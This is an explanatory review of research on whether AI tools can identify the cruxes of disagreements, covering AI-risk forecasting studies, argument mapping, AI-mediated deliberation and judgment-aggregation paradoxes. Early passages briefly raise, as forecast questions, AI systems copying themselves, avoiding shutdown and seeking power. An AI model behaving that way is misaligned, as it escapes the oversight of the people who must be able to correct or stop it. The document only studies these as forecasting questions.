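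The gap between them is now 24 points. It would grow to 34.5 points after a "yes" and shrink to 14.5 after a "no". Their probabilities for the discovery average 25 percent, which makes the expected gap 0.25 × 34.5 + 0.75 × 14.5 = 19.5 points. On average, then, we would expect resolving the crux to close 4.5 points of the gap, or about 19 percent.

This works only if the two people disagree about the crux. If they gave it the same probability, and each person's forecasts were consistent, the expected gap could never be smaller than the present one. The present gap is the absolute value of the average difference between their forecasts, which can't exceed the average absolute difference. A double crux has the same structure, since both people accept the same if-then statements but disagree about whether the "if" part is true.

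The real cruxes would close much less of the gap than the one in this example. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35 percent. This figure is based on participants' own estimates of how they would react, which may be wrong.

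Cruxes for individuals were somewhat more informative. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For instance, someone who thinks a catastrophe is 25 percent likely might have a question with a 20 percent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. The question's value of information is about 0.042 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for knowing the outcome.

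The most informative questions for the two groups were mostly different, so one person's crux was often of little interest to the other. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while sceptics would learn more from the development of lethal technologies or from seeing an AI system seek power in a harmful way.

By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Adversarial collaborations in general have mixed effects on belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in one, about 34 percent said beliefs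 had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

So an AI system that names a crux accounting for a small part of a dispute may be doing about as well as anyone could, but it should report how small that part is. The 2030 deadline also ruled out many possible cruxes, and the groups had very different expectations about the longer term. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

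### Do opponents in the AI debate disagree about values?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and others. Two language models independently extracted each guest's arguments, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that the guests had left unstated.

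Each premise went into one of five categories: facts about the past or present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and value judgements. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and recorded where they conflicted. They called a conflict a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. This is a little like asking the speakers for a crux, except that the models, rather than the speakers, judged which conflicts would remain.

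Value differences made up 11 percent of the root conflicts about existential risk and 7 percent of those about jobs, and were never the largest source of conflict. Most of the rest concerned causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

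Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. In a separate episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such benefits, but he valued human contact more and doubted that an artificial partner could provide the same good. Value judgements made up 25.6 percent of the premises in this debate and 33.4 percent of the conflicts, but the sample was small, so that difference could be due to chance. Claims about causes were still the largest source, at 42 percent of root conflicts.

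One objection is that people often leave their values unsaid. In the podcast data, 42.5 percent of value judgements were unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. Someone analysing only what the guests said could easily mistake silence for agreement.

Koçak and colleagues offer two defences. One is that their system recovers unstated premises by assuming that each speaker means to be coherent and adding whatever the argument needs. Two doctoral students checked 200 reconstructed arguments from 30 speakers. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. That is a good result, but the students were not the speakers themselves, and they compared the arguments with AI-written summaries of the interviews.

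Assuming that a person's argument is coherent also reveals some of their values much more easily than others. LeCun's argument makes sense only if extinction is bad, so a system can supply that premise. But his argument can be coherent without any view on how much benefit to people alive today would justify a small increase in the risk of extinction. Two people who agree that extinction is terrible and technology is good could still differ sharply over that trade-off.

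Their other defence is that Rosenberg and colleagues gave opposing experts months to talk, long enough for unspoken values to surface, and reached the same conclusion. But those experts were trying to explain why the two sides gave different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, so values were unlikely to appear among the premises even if they explained much of what the two sides wanted governments to do. The probability that the study focused on was not a crux for one sceptic's view about policy, since he thought the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

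Many of the podcast guests' conclusions were also predictions. But in separate episodes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio each discussed whether job losses from AI call for urgent action. When the models compared their arguments, two of the four root conflicts they found were about values. A dispute about what Congress should do, as in the kidney case, may resemble Altman's and Dalio's arguments more than LeCun's and Yampolskiy's.

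Counting conflicts doesn't show which ones matter most. Ruth and Daniel could disagree about ten facts and one value, yet reach different conclusions only because of the value.

### Judging what changes someone's mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, they mark that reply with a delta symbol. The forum therefore has thousands of cases where posters have identified a reply that changed their mind.

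*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the role of the poster, read each reply separately, and said whether it had changed their view. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54 percent. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 (barely above chance) to 0.178.

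The researchers also sorted the posts by whether they defended a claim of fact, value or policy. About 45 percent defended claims of value, 28 percent claims of fact and 27 percent claims of policy. The models did about equally badly on all three, so these results don't support the idea that AI understands factual disputes but not moral ones.

The models' errors do suggest how a system could miss a crux. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If Ruth's best chance of persuading Daniel is a consideration he never mentioned, a system with the same bias could overlook it. The models also agreed with each other much more than with the posters, so taking a vote among several of them would probably not help much.

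The test is only loosely about cruxes, because the models judged replies that people had written and did not have to name the premise on which a view depended. A reply aimed at the right premise can also fail because it is rude or because the poster never read it properly. A person reading the same thread might not do much better than the models.

### Would the holder accept the statement?

A system can also fail at an earlier stage, by attributing to Daniel a view that he would not recognise. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check for this, called an ideological Turing test. Someone writes a defence of a view they reject, and judges who hold the view read it alongside defences by real believers. The writer passes if the judges can't tell which is the imitation.

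Rosenberg and colleagues used a looser version of this idea. In their calls, sceptics and concerned participants had to summarise each other's views. The researchers found that both did this well, yet the two groups' forecasts barely converged. Stating an opponent's view accurately may be necessary for finding a crux, but it isn't enough.

For an AI system, the test would be to have it write a case against paying kidney donors, mix this with cases by real opponents, and ask other opponents to pick out the imitation. Passing would show that the system can sound like an opponent of payment, but not that it understands Daniel, whose reasons may be unusual. A better test of that would be to show Daniel two reconstructions, one based on his own statement and one on another opponent's, and ask him which is his. If he likes both equally, his approval of the first is little evidence that it is faithful.

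Neither the podcast study nor the ChangeMyView study asked people to judge a model's statement of their own view. The closest result for values comes from the trial of moral graph elicitation, where most participants felt well represented. But the chatbot had interviewed them first, and they had no alternative version to compare with their own.

### Which of the four tests have researchers run on value disputes?

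Researchers have run parts of each of the four tests, but none of the studies covered so far ran a complete test on cruxes that AI had named in a value dispute.

| Test | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Participants in moral graph elicitation felt well represented | A check that people recognise the crux a system attributes to them, and prefer it to a plausible alternative |
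| Decisive | The kidney survey changed a premise and recorded who switched; Chen and colleagues had models judge what changed people's minds, including about values | A crux that a system names first, followed by a change to that premise |
| Stable | Argument maps varied when researchers reran the same system; Dai and colleagues found that similar cruxes could score very differently | The same moral dispute in several wordings, with a comparison of the cruxes that a system names |
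| Even-handed | Models misread arguments about the death penalty more often on one side than the other | A count of wrongly named cruxes for each side of a dispute |

The test of decisiveness is the most important of these, and it wouldn't be hard to run. A researcher could repeat the kidney survey but first collect a written statement from each respondent, have a system use the statements to predict who would switch, and compare the predictions with the votes. The same design would work for a value premise if the researcher varied the sellers' circumstances instead of the number of transplants.

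## Does setting out the arguments help people who disagree?

A system could name the right crux without helping Ruth and Daniel. Setting out their arguments might help them follow the reasoning, understand each other, or reach a decision both can accept, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Daniel could map Ruth's argument perfectly and still believe that she doesn't care about the poor. They could also sign a joint statement without understanding each other.

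Most of the evidence on argument maps comes from semester-long courses, while most of the evidence on AI comes from sessions of an hour or less.

### Learning to follow an argument

Much of the research on argument mapping began at the University of Melbourne in the late 1990s. Students on a critical thinking course spent most of a semester mapping the arguments in short texts, using software designed for the purpose. Van Gelder, who designed the course, reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) that their scores on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test rose by about 20 percent, or 0.87 standard deviations. That gain would put an average student ahead of about four-fifths of the class as it was at the start. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from being at university or from taking any critical thinking course.

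An inventor's enthusiasm can also raise results by itself. To test for this, the Melbourne team handed the lectures to an outsider. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes taking over a first-year class of about 135 students as a sceptic with little teaching experience. The class gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder. However, van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups in Twardy's class.

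Twardy also describes the students' mistakes, and two of them matter for finding cruxes. The most common was to draw premises that work together as if they were separate reasons. Daniel claims that most sellers would need the money, and that buying a kidney from someone in need is exploitation. Together these claims make up a single reason, which fails if either is false. A student who drew them as two separate reasons would conclude that Daniel could give up one and rely on the other, so neither would look like a crux.

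The other mistake was to leave out hidden premises. The course taught a check called the Rabbit Rule, which requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear somewhere in each reason. The idea is that you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits. Daniel's conclusion is about what the law should allow, but his stated reasons mention only poverty and exploitation, so a student applying the rule would look for a premise about the law. The students all knew the rule, but for the first half of the semester they usually failed to apply it, and the premise they missed was often the one the argument most depended on.

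Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, pooled 119 results from 52 studies that had tested students before and after a course. These were the average gains over one semester:

| Type of course | Results | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with argument mapping | 10 | 0.68 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, without mapping | 16 | 0.34 |
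| Critical thinking in another department | 5 | 0.40 |
| Another subject with some critical thinking | 27 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy without critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 |
| Another subject without critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 |

Students in the courses with the most mapping practice gained 0.78. In a later pool of 26 studies, van Gelder found an average gain of about 0.7 for all mapping courses and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive. These comparisons involve different students and teachers, often at different universities, so something other than the maps may explain the gap. The two analyses are also closely related, since van Gelder supervised the thesis and his team had collected much of its data. As of 2015, he knew of no large trial that had randomly assigned students to a course with mapping or a similar course without it.

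*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a fair comparison. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises and received detailed comments. For comparison, the researchers recruited 56 other first-years, focusing on those who had wanted a place in the seminar.

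Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. This is an effect of d = 0.71, where d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar also marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 from an ordinary philosophy course. The seminar students' essays showed a better understanding of the arguments (d = 0.97).

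Princeton's enrolment procedures ruled out random assignment here too. The comparison group had no other intensive training, so Cullen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the maps from the effect of many hours of practice with feedback. They also criticise the California test, which most earlier mapping studies used. In studies that used both tests, students gained only a third as much on the law school questions as on the California test.

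Practice may matter more than the maps. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) complains that outsiders who test his method usually fail to get his results. He blames them for leaving out essential ingredients, above all the large amount of practice. If he is right, showing Ruth and Daniel a finished map for ten minutes won't make them better reasoners, though it might still help them with the argument in front of them.

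Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested that more modest benefit in a randomised experiment, reported in *Graphionale*. They had 204 people solve puzzles with the help of an AI system's reasoning, shown either as an argument map or as text with headings and bullet points. The content was the same in both formats. Each person answered a puzzle, read the reasoning, and could then change their answer. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the AI argued for a wrong answer.

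On verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park, people who saw maps were 14 percentage points less likely to end up with the AI's wrong answer and 13 points more likely to reject it and choose the right one. The benefit came from the hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes, the maps made people worse at judging when to trust the AI. In both cases people preferred the format they did worse with. They found maps of verbal reasoning tiring and unsatisfying, and maps of visual reasoning engaging.

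Ruth and Daniel's dispute is verbal, so an argument map might help them notice a bad inference. But the puzzles had correct answers, and the errors were missing evidence, false evidence or faulty conclusions, not disputed value premises. User ratings are also a poor guide to whether a map is working, yet the developers of many tools have collected little else.

### Understanding the person on the other side

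One early experiment with AI in live political conversations focused on tone. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had a language model suggest more considerate wordings to people discussing gun control online with someone who disagreed. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation but didn't change anyone's position on guns or the substance of what the pairs discussed. With this kind of help, Ruth and Daniel could talk pleasantly for an hour without getting to the question of consent.

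A more recent study, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), had some participants talk to an AI alone before a group discussion. It randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot about a policy, reflecting on the policy without help, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

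The people who reflected without help got the same three questions as the people with the chatbot: what their view was and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. The chatbot could follow up on the answers and was instructed not to persuade, praise or criticise.

A language model then scored each message for how well it justified a position, how respectfully it treated other people's demands and objections, and whether it looked for agreement. Groups that used the chatbot scored higher than groups that watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that reflected without help (d = 0.27). About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting without help made no detectable difference compared with watching the video.

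The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, where the advantage over the video was d = 0.38. This is encouraging for the use of AI in disputes, but the same model, Google's gemma-4-31b-it, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it could have given higher scores for habits of expression that people had picked up from it. Li and colleagues checked the scores against a second model, had people check a sample of 108 messages, and found the scores reliable, but neither check was designed to detect that bias.

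Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents than those who had reflected alone (d = 0.15), and said they understood opponents' reasons better (d = 0.17). These effects are small. With d = 0.15, a randomly chosen chatbot user would report more empathy than a randomly chosen person who had reflected alone about 54 percent of the time. After the discussion, most of the differences between the three groups had faded.

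They are also people's own ratings of how well they understood. Daniel could say he understands Ruth's reasons perfectly while wrongly thinking she supports payment only because it would save lives. To check, a researcher could ask him to write down her reasons and then ask her whether he got them right.

From start to finish, people shifted by an average of about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, whether they used the chatbot, reflected alone or watched the video. But more of the chatbot users changed their rating before the discussion: 30 percent, compared with 23 percent of those who reflected alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot led people to imagine a discussion beforehand, which gave them some of its benefits early. Reflecting alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did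 (d = 0.14), perhaps because they used the time to rehearse their own arguments.

Sway, by contrast, puts an AI facilitator inside the conversation. It pairs students who disagree for private text chats, and the AI helps them examine their reasoning. Its founder, Simon Cullen, also led the Princeton study. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 100 educational institutions in North America have used Sway, and that Sway judges success by whether students understood the reasoning of the person they disagreed with. Cullen reports, from nearly 14,000 of these chats, that almost half of the students are surprised by how good their opponents' reasons are.

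Surprise is a good sign, because it suggests that the students had underestimated their opponents. But the figure doesn't show that they now describe those opponents correctly, and there is no comparison with students who talked without the AI. Many people might be pleasantly surprised by any private conversation with a classmate who disagrees with them.

### Mapping a debate as a group

Mapping arguments adds work when a group has to decide something. Users of the Deliberatorium, a website described by Klein, Spada and Paulson, build maps of proposals and the arguments for and against them. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Klein, Spada and Calabretta) reports a trial in which over 400 members of the Italian Democratic Party debated how to reform the country's electoral law. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto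 and colleagues, 2018) compares the map-based debate with one on a traditional web forum.

The forum produced more activity and ideas than the Deliberatorium, and its users had a higher opinion of the collaboration. But it also produced more repetition, and a few speakers became central to the discussion. On the Deliberatorium, members gave more arguments for each idea and spent more of their effort reading and rating other people's posts. The site also did more to connect members of different subgroups.

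The Deliberatorium's results would be more useful than the forum's for finding cruxes, because the search needs several arguments about the same proposal and repeated ideas don't help. However, people took part less in the Deliberatorium and enjoyed it less. A language model could save people some of the work by drawing the map from ordinary conversation, as ArgsBase does, but the map would then contain the model's mistakes. None of these measures shows whether the party ended up with a better law, or with one that more members accepted.

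### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine to find statements that people with opposing views can accept. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of its developers explain how it works and why they think it is needed. One of their examples is the redesign of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and experts praised the result, but the consultation took 20 years.

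The machine works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If one draft would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins.
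5. The members rank several statements chosen in this way and write critiques of the one that comes first. The machine drafts new statements in the light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

At the end, the members choose between the original winning statement and the revised one. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

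The original experiments, published in *Science* in 2024, involved more than 5,700 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is modestly above the 50 percent expected if people had no preference, but the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. People also approved more of the revised statements than the first ones. Groups were less divided after the process, and in a demographically representative UK sample, different groups moved in the same direction on some topics.

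The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority opinions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that they converted every opinion and every winning statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimated how much each person's opinion had contributed to the winner. Majority and minority opinions counted roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them before the critiques, but minority opinions counted for more than their share afterwards.

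So the machine didn't just write down what most people thought. But similarity in meaning is a loose standard for finding cruxes. A statement could be similar to Daniel's opinion because it mentions the poor several times, and still omit his reason for opposing payment.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel used the machine and it returned this: "We want fewer people to die waiting for a kidney. Any change in the law should respect donors' choices and protect people in financial difficulty." Both could sign it, and it would be useful because it records that each accepts the other's concern as legitimate, a form of meta-consensus. But it doesn't address whether consent given under financial pressure is good enough, and Congress would still have to decide whether to pass the tax credit.

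The machine is designed to select the wording it predicts people will rank highly, so it will choose a draft that names the crux only if it predicts they will prefer that draft to one that doesn't. Daniel could say in his critique that the statement leaves out the crux, and the next version might then name it, but that depends on Daniel knowing what the crux is.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Several critics object to the Habermas Machine's aim of producing agreement. Zaghouani summarises an argument by Volpe that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't hold that deliberation should be designed to end in consensus, and a system that optimises for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to argue on their own terms. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view about what deliberation is for. She and Oleart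 add that such tools can turn political conflicts into technical problems.

In the kidney case, if Daniel thinks the tax credit would exploit desperate people, he may want Ruth to answer that charge, and a statement that everyone can sign lets her avoid it. But legislators who have to vote on a bill next month need something they can agree on, and Sunstein's judges and conservationists agreed without settling their deeper differences.

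Tessler and colleagues say the machine's job is to find common ground, which is a narrower claim than the one its critics sometimes attack. They leave gathering opinions and running the discussion to people or other systems. They also point out that its designers can choose how to combine the rankings. An earlier version could weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person, and a different voting rule could give minorities more influence. This answers the worry that majorities will dominate, but not Volpe's objection, because the group would still be voting on statements to endorse.

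Chooi and colleagues ask which voting rule would protect minorities. They object to the Schulze method because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. Their example has 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult to each neutral statement, the insult wins.

One proposal is to choose a statement from the proportional veto core, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Every group of voters can block some statements, in proportion to the group's size. A group can block a statement if the share of statements that all its members prefer to it, plus the group's share of the voters, is more than 100 percent.

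For example, suppose ten people are choosing among ten statements about payment, and four of them oppose payment. The opponents make up 40 percent, so they can block any statement if they all prefer at least seven others to it. If they agree on which three statements are worst, they can rule out all three, even if the six supporters rank one of those three first. The supporters, at 60 percent, can rule out their five worst in the same way. At least one statement always survives, and the group can find one by taking turns striking out the statements they like least.

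A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so nobody can check them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore require a group to exceed the usual threshold by a small tolerance, ε, before it can block a statement. They prove that a program can find an acceptable statement with high probability by sampling roughly 1/ε² statements and asking people about their least favourites a similar number of times. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many samples and questions, and no method can do fundamentally better.

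In tests on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for a range of invented people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. Nobody has shown that real people would be happier with the results.

A veto would protect Daniel's side from a statement like "Consent is good enough even when the seller is desperate," but it wouldn't by itself produce one like "We disagree about whether a desperate seller can consent." Both sides might choose not to veto that neutral description of the crux, but the machine would have to draft it first. Zaghouani proposes a more direct remedy, which requires every draft to include a line naming the unresolved value conflicts. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents what they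 said, normally up to three times a round. The proposal describes a system and a plan for testing it, but reports no results.

### Does naming the crux make a difference?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling people what their crux is. The chatbot in the study by Li and colleagues came nearest, because it asked for the main consideration behind a person's view. But it wasn't instructed to ask whether the person would change their mind without that consideration. It also talked to each person separately and had no information about the others in the group, so it could not look for a double crux. The improvement in the discussions could have come from the follow-up questions, whatever they were about.

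To separate the two, a researcher could have the same chatbot interview pairs of opponents, then give each pair a short note about their disagreement. Half the pairs, chosen at random, would get a note naming what the chatbot took to be their double crux. The other half would get a note naming a real disagreement that the chatbot considered unimportant. Ruth and Daniel might read either that they disagree about whether a desperate seller can consent or that they disagree about how dangerous the operation is. If pairs did equally well with either note, the benefit would come from having a specific topic to discuss rather than from finding the crux.

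The researcher would need to measure understanding and agreement separately, because naming the crux could improve understanding while making agreement less likely. Once Ruth and Daniel learn that they disagree about consent, and that no study of kidney sellers will settle it, each may be able to explain the other's view more accurately. They may also be less willing to sign a statement that leaves out their disagreement about consent.

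## Can the choice of premises decide the outcome?

People who can't agree on a joint statement can still vote, and an AI system that has reconstructed their arguments could put its list of premises to the vote. Even if people really do disagree about every premise on the list and the system records everyone's view correctly, its choice of premises can decide whether the group supports or opposes paying kidney donors.

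Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Maya agree that the law should allow payment if it saves lives overall and does not exploit the sellers, and that otherwise it should not. They vote like this:

| | Payment saves lives overall | Payment does not exploit | The law should allow payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Daniel | yes | no | no |
| Maya | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

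Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group therefore supports payment if the three vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, but opposes it if they vote on payment directly.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma. Because of it, software that counts votes on each step, like the tool for the hunting debate, can accept an argument that every user rejects.

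Longer lists can make the mismatch more extreme. Suppose a group has five objections to payment, and a different fifth of the members holds each one. Everyone opposes payment, but a system could truthfully report that each objection lost by four to one.

Voting on the premises on Ruth's list can turn a majority against payment into a decision for it, but never the reverse. Anyone who thinks the law should allow payment must accept every premise, so a majority for payment would carry them all. The bias reverses if each reason on the list would be enough by itself to justify payment, such as saving lives or the right to sell. Most people might then support payment for one reason or the other, but a vote on each reason would reject it if neither had a majority. A system that always used the same format could therefore favour one side without misreporting anyone's view.

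### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They ask for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of views, as long as each person's views are complete and consistent.
- It gives everyone's judgements equal weight.
- It treats all statements alike, and the group's view of a statement depends only on what people think of that statement.
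- It gives the group a view on every statement, without contradictions, and the group accepts whatever follows from its views.

No rule can meet all of them when two or more people judge two or more separate premises and the combination of those premises.

The votes above prove this for a group of three. Exactly two people support each of three statements: payment saves lives, it does not exploit, and the law should not allow it. A rule that treats all people alike and all statements alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because the two premises imply that the law should allow payment. If it rejects them all, the group must hold that payment doesn't save lives, that it does exploit, and that the law should allow it anyway.

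A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it can let a chairperson decide, or accept a statement only if more than a certain share of members support it. With three statements to decide, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two-thirds. Ruth, Daniel and Maya would therefore all have to agree, so they would reach no view on any of the three statements.

Majority voting also gives consistent results if the members can be put in an order where, on every statement, the people who say yes are all at one end. Suppose Omar, who thinks payment would neither save lives nor avoid exploitation, replaces Maya. The order Ruth, Daniel, Omar then meets this condition. Daniel is in the middle, so the majority always agrees with him, and his views are consistent. No such order exists for Ruth, Daniel and Maya, because each of them is alone on one of the three statements,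 so all three would have to be at an end.

The remaining option is to vote only on the premises and derive everything else from the results. But someone has to decide which statements count as premises, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" that would settle this. People often disagree about which statement is the premise and which is the conclusion.

### Dividing the same question differently

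Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, show that the result can depend on how someone divides the question, even when everyone agrees on what they are deciding. They adapt a 1991 German debate about moving the parliament and the government from Bonn to Berlin. An imaginary committee of three could vote on whether to move each institution, or on whether to move the parliament and whether both institutions should be in the same city. Either pair of answers settles whether both should move, but the same three people can approve moving both under one pair of questions and reject it under the other.

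A mediator could make the same substitution in the kidney question, replacing the premise about exploitation with the claim that concern for patients and concern for sellers support the same answer. That claim is true if payment saves lives without exploiting anyone, or if it exploits people without saving lives. The law should then allow payment if it saves lives and the two concerns support the same answer. Both conditions are met only when payment saves lives without exploiting anyone, as before.

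| | Payment saves lives overall | The two concerns point the same way | The law should allow payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Daniel | yes | no | no |
| Maya | no | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **no** | **no** |

Nobody has changed their mind about anything, but a vote on the premises now goes against payment.

Agreeing with the majority on payment doesn't make the mediator's version better, because the results swap if Omar takes Maya's place again. Most of the group then thinks payment is exploitative, so the original premises lead to a decision against it. On the mediator's list, Omar says the two concerns coincide, since both count against payment. Ruth also says they coincide, and she and Daniel think payment saves lives. Both premises therefore get a majority, and the group supports payment although two of its three members oppose it.

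The choice of premises also affects who appears to have a crux. On the original list, Maya rejects only the premise that payment saves lives, so that is her crux. On the mediator's list she rejects both premises, so a system that changed one and held the other fixed would report that she has no single crux. Omar, who really has none, would appear to have one. If the system changes his view about saving lives but keeps his view that the two concerns coincide, it implicitly reverses his view on exploitation too, and he comes out in favour of payment.

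Asking Maya would expose the mistake. If she learned that payment saved lives, she would probably decide that the two concerns coincide, not that payment exploits people. This is a good reason to prefer the original list for finding cruxes. Evidence about the supply of kidneys needn't change anyone's view of exploitation, but it would change their view of whether the two concerns coincide. Cariani and colleagues discuss a similar appeal to premises that people can judge separately, and reply that nobody has shown that every question can be divided that way. Even when a question can be, the dilemma remains, because deciding by the premises on the original list overrules the majority of Ruth, Daniel and Maya.

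Someone who controls the list of premises can deliberately steer the outcome. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although most members think they won't. The chair takes that question off the agenda and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would mean rising prices. A different majority says yes to each, and the two answers imply that prices will rise.

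Dietrich proves that, on any agenda with more than one real issue, a rule can fully prevent such manipulation only if it lets one person decide everything or ignores the votes altogether. Full prevention means that no choice of agenda can reverse any of the group's judgements, including those it only implies. A group can protect the points on which everyone agrees, stated or implied, but only by adopting the complete set of views of some member, who need not be the same each time.

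Cariani and colleagues reach a similar result for rules whose outcome doesn't depend on how the question is divided. With enough separate premises (three for a group of three, ten for a group of a thousand), such a rule must always adopt one member's complete set of views. It can't give everyone equal weight, because it needs a way to choose when all the members differ. Unless the same member always decides, members can sometimes get their way on a point by misreporting their views.

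A group that allows ties can treat everyone equally and choose the most common complete set of views. For Ruth, Daniel and Maya, this produces a three-way tie. Suppose that in a larger group, 35 percent share Ruth's views, 33 percent share Daniel's and 32 percent share Maya's. Ruth's set wins, and the group supports payment although 65 percent of its members oppose it.

### Argument maps and value rankings

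Drawing an argument map doesn't remove the problem. Rahwan and Tohmé studied the obvious way to combine people's labellings, which is to give each argument the label that most people give it. The five-argument kidney map has only two attacks on the case for payment, that payment exploits the poor and that it would drive out unpaid donors. Ruth, Daniel and Maya reject each attack by two to one, so the labelling rules require the group to accept the case for payment, but two of the three reject it.

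Voting can't produce an incoherent result on the smaller map, because a person's label for one argument fixes their labels for the other two, so the votes on all three match. Adding the factual dispute made the map more accurate but also made an incoherent result possible. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) proves that no method of combining labellings can meet a set of minimal conditions, but it also identifies shapes of map on which voting on each argument separately always works.

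Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, also require that no member have to defend a group decision that goes against their own beliefs. Their most cautious method starts by accepting only the arguments everyone accepts, rejecting only those everyone rejects, and leaving the rest undecided. It then adjusts these labels if they break the rules. For Ruth, Daniel and Maya, all five arguments end up undecided, which describes their dispute fairly but doesn't tell Congress what to do.

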